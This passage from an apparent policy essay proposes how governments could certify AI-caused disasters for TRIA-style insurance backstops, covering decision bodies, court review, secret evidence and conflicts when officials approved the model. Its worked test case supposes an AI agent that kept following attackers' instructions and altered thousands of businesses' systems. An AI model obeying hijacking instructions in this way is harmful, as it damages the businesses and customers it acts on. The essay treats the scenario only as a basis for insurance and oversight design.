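An AI certifier has to answer questions that call for different skills. Engineers can best determine what the agents did. People who know insurance should decide which claims belong together and how large they are. Committing billions of dollars of public money is a political decision, and voters should be able to hold someone responsible for it.

A minister can act quickly, as Australia's Treasurer did two days after the Bondi shooting. But everyone could see what had happened there. A minister deciding whether an AI agent or an ordinary software fault had corrupted thousands of systems would depend almost entirely on advisers, and would face pressure from the companies and voters who stood to gain.

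A technical agency could assess the evidence itself. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had that ability after Three Mile Island but still took almost 13 months to decide. An agency that regulates AI would also be judging a disaster that its own rules had failed to prevent.

A government can appoint an expert board of engineers and insurance specialists before any disaster, but members without a stake in the result are hard to find. Many people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies, and many insurance experts work for firms that would receive the money. Fixed terms, published financial interests and a rule that members withdraw from cases involving a recent employer would reduce the problem.

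Tribunals are better at settling a dispute than at making the first decision, because they need two sides and a body of evidence. The British tribunal would also be hard to copy in the United States. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by a department head could not make decisions for the executive branch that no senior official could review. A tribunal whose members were chosen partly by insurers and whose rulings bound the Treasury Secretary would probably face the same objection.

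The most workable American arrangement would have a board make the factual findings and the Secretary decide whether to certify. The board would publish what the AI did, which losses belong to the event and how large they are. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for departing from those findings, and a federal appeals court could review those reasons. This would keep a politically accountable person in charge while making the evidence harder to ignore.

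### What finality leaves open

Under TRIA, by contrast, the Treasury Secretary may not delegate the decision, and no court may review it. The ban on delegation makes one person responsible, so a Secretary cannot blame an unpopular refusal on a junior official. But if an AI catastrophe stopped payments or closed markets, the Secretary would also be handling a financial emergency and might have little time for certification.

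The case for barring court review is that insurers and customers need to rely on the certification decision. If a court annulled a certificate two years later, Treasury might try to recover what it had paid, and businesses whose claims had failed under a terrorism exclusion might demand payment. But without review, no court could correct a mistake. If officials misread an AI agent's logs and refused to certify a $6 billion disaster, the insurers could only ask Congress for help.

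Even under TRIA, many disputes over a disaster could end up in court. An insurer and its customer could disagree about whether the certified act caused a particular loss. For example, a shop's computers might have failed on the day of an attack because of an old hard drive. An insurer could probably also sue over how much Treasury owed it, because the statute bars court review of the decision to certify but not of the calculation of payments.

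Constitutional claims might also survive. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a former CIA employee challenged his dismissal under a law that left such decisions to the agency's director. The Supreme Court rejected review under ordinary administrative law but allowed his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly excluded them. An insurer might use this argument if it had evidence that a Secretary refused certification to punish it for criticizing the president.

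It would be harder to argue that the Secretary had simply broken the statute, for instance by certifying an act that caused only $3 million of losses. *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958) lets courts stop an agency that violates a clear statutory limit, but they rarely do so, and an express ban on review further weakens such a claim. A business that lost its cover because the Secretary certified an act after the House bill's deadline would face the same difficulty.

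### Secret evidence

An AI scheme that certified events without assigning blame would need much less intelligence and police evidence than TRIA does, but some of its evidence would still be sensitive. An agent's logs might contain details of an unrepaired flaw in software used by thousands of water companies and working instructions for exploiting it. They might also contain customers' data or details of how a developer builds its models. The certifier could publish the dates, the number of businesses affected and the types of change the agent made, and withhold the instructions until the companies had repaired the flaw.

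Someone outside the government should still be able to test the withheld evidence. Britain's tribunal hears it in private and gives the excluded side a summary. In the United States, a group that the Secretary of State designates as a foreign terrorist organization can seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington. The government may show the judges classified material that the group never sees. In 2010, that court sent back a decision about the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran because the State Department had not given the group a proper chance to answer the unclassified evidence. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to abolish court review, though it does require the review to be designed carefully.

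### When the government has approved the model

A government may also have its own interest in how people understand an AI disaster, for example if it is a large customer of the company involved. In July 2025, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That month, a presidential order put the Commerce Department in charge of a program to promote exports of American AI.

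Since June 2026, the US government has also influenced which models reach the public. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that lets officials examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no license, but on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

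If officials had examined and allowed a model that then caused a catastrophe, certifying the catastrophe would draw attention to their mistake, so they might prefer to call it an ordinary cyberattack. An administration quarreling with the developer might have the opposite motive, because certifying an AI catastrophe would support its case for tighter controls. Insurers would have trouble detecting either bias. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about how the framework operates (The Information, November 2026).

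No AI scheme exists, so there is no evidence that this kind of conflict of interest has distorted a certification. Terrorism is only a partial comparison, because the Treasury Secretary does not approve the weapons used in attacks. But TRIA's procedure, if applied to AI, would leave the conflict unchecked, because one cabinet member could decide whether to certify an event without giving reasons, after consulting colleagues who might have approved the model.

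The political stakes would be lower if the certificate did not assign fault. The officials who examined the model should have to give the board their test results but should not vote on whether the disaster qualifies. If the Treasury Secretary took part in the decision to release the model, the statute could assign certification to another Senate-confirmed official. An appeals court would matter most in these cases, because its judges would have had no part in clearing or buying the model.

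### A possible procedure

The following procedure combines the American Insurance Association's two-step decision, Britain's 21-day limit and the House bill's longer deadlines with the board, advance payment and court review discussed above. No government uses it, and no single source proposes all of it.

1. Any insurer with losses from the event can ask for certification. Treasury must announce within five days that it is considering the request, and the developer and deployer must preserve their records.
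2. Within 21 days of the request, the Secretary decides whether to issue a provisional certificate. The board needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the event meets the definition and that insured losses will pass the threshold.
3. Within 15 days of a provisional certificate, Treasury advances each eligible insurer a quarter of the federal payment it expects.
4. Within 90 days of the provisional decision, the board publishes its findings and the Secretary makes a final decision. If important evidence is missing, the Secretary can extend this to one year after the event ended.
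5. Insurers and affected policyholders have 30 days to appeal. The court can consider whether the Secretary misread the statute, ignored important evidence or acted without adequate reasons, but it does not repeat the whole investigation.

A provisional certificate should not activate any exclusion in a private policy. Otherwise, a business could lose its cover in April because of a certificate that officials withdraw in July. If the final certificate activates exclusions, customers should keep any money insurers have already paid them.

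The statute also needs a rule for when the Secretary misses a deadline. Under the House bill, the act never qualifies if the Secretary makes no decision. That would be harsh on insurers who had received an advance payment and would have to return the money because an official was slow. A better rule would let insurers ask the court to order a decision within 14 days. A refusal based only on the size of the losses should not be final.

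Paying quickly means accepting some wrong payments. An insurer that received an advance might go bankrupt before repaying it. Limiting the advance to a quarter keeps that loss small, and Treasury could also require a first claim on the insurer's reinsurance payments.

### Running the test case through it

In this example, day 1 of the test case is March 1, so the harmful changes end on March 9. The insurer with a $0.8 billion deductible owes its customers $1.3 billion. The layer covers single events above $3 billion and uses TRIA's 80 percent federal share, as in the earlier calculations.

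| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Request | An insurer asks for certification, and the developer and deployer must keep all records |
| March 17 | Announcement | Treasury says publicly that it is considering the event |
| April 2 | Provisional certificate | Logs show that one agent changed many businesses' systems, and early estimates put insured losses between $4.5 billion and $7.0 billion |
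| April 17 | Advance | Treasury pays the insurer $100 million, a quarter of the $400 million it expects |
| July 1 | Final decision | The Secretary decides how much of the nine days qualifies |
| July 31 | Appeal deadline | Insurers and policyholders must file any challenge |

The wide range of early estimates does not delay the provisional certificate, because even the lowest is $1.5 billion above the threshold. Officials do not need to identify the criminals by April 2 either.

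The board has to decide by July 1 which losses form the event. If it includes all nine days, the full $6.0 billion qualifies and the insurer receives the remaining $300 million. If the statute uses a 168-hour window, only the first $5.0 billion qualifies. The insurer is then owed about $230 million in total, so it receives another $130 million.

If the board counts only the three days when the attackers had access, the qualifying loss is $3.5 billion and the insurer's share is below its deductible, so the insurer would have to return the $100 million. It could appeal by July 31 if, for example, the board had ignored logs showing that the agent was still following the attackers' instructions on day 9. The repayment should wait until the court rules.

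An appeal could take months. The federal appeals court in Washington took seven months to decide TikTok's challenge to the 2024 law that could ban it, even though Congress had sent the case straight there. At that pace, a ruling on the test case would come around the end of February. Customers would not have to wait for the ruling, because their insurers would already owe them the $6.0 billion whatever the court decided.

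Under the House bill's timetable, a Secretary who started the process on April 1 would have until July 30 to decide, and insurers would receive no federal money before then. TRIA's current rules set no deadline for the Secretary's decision.
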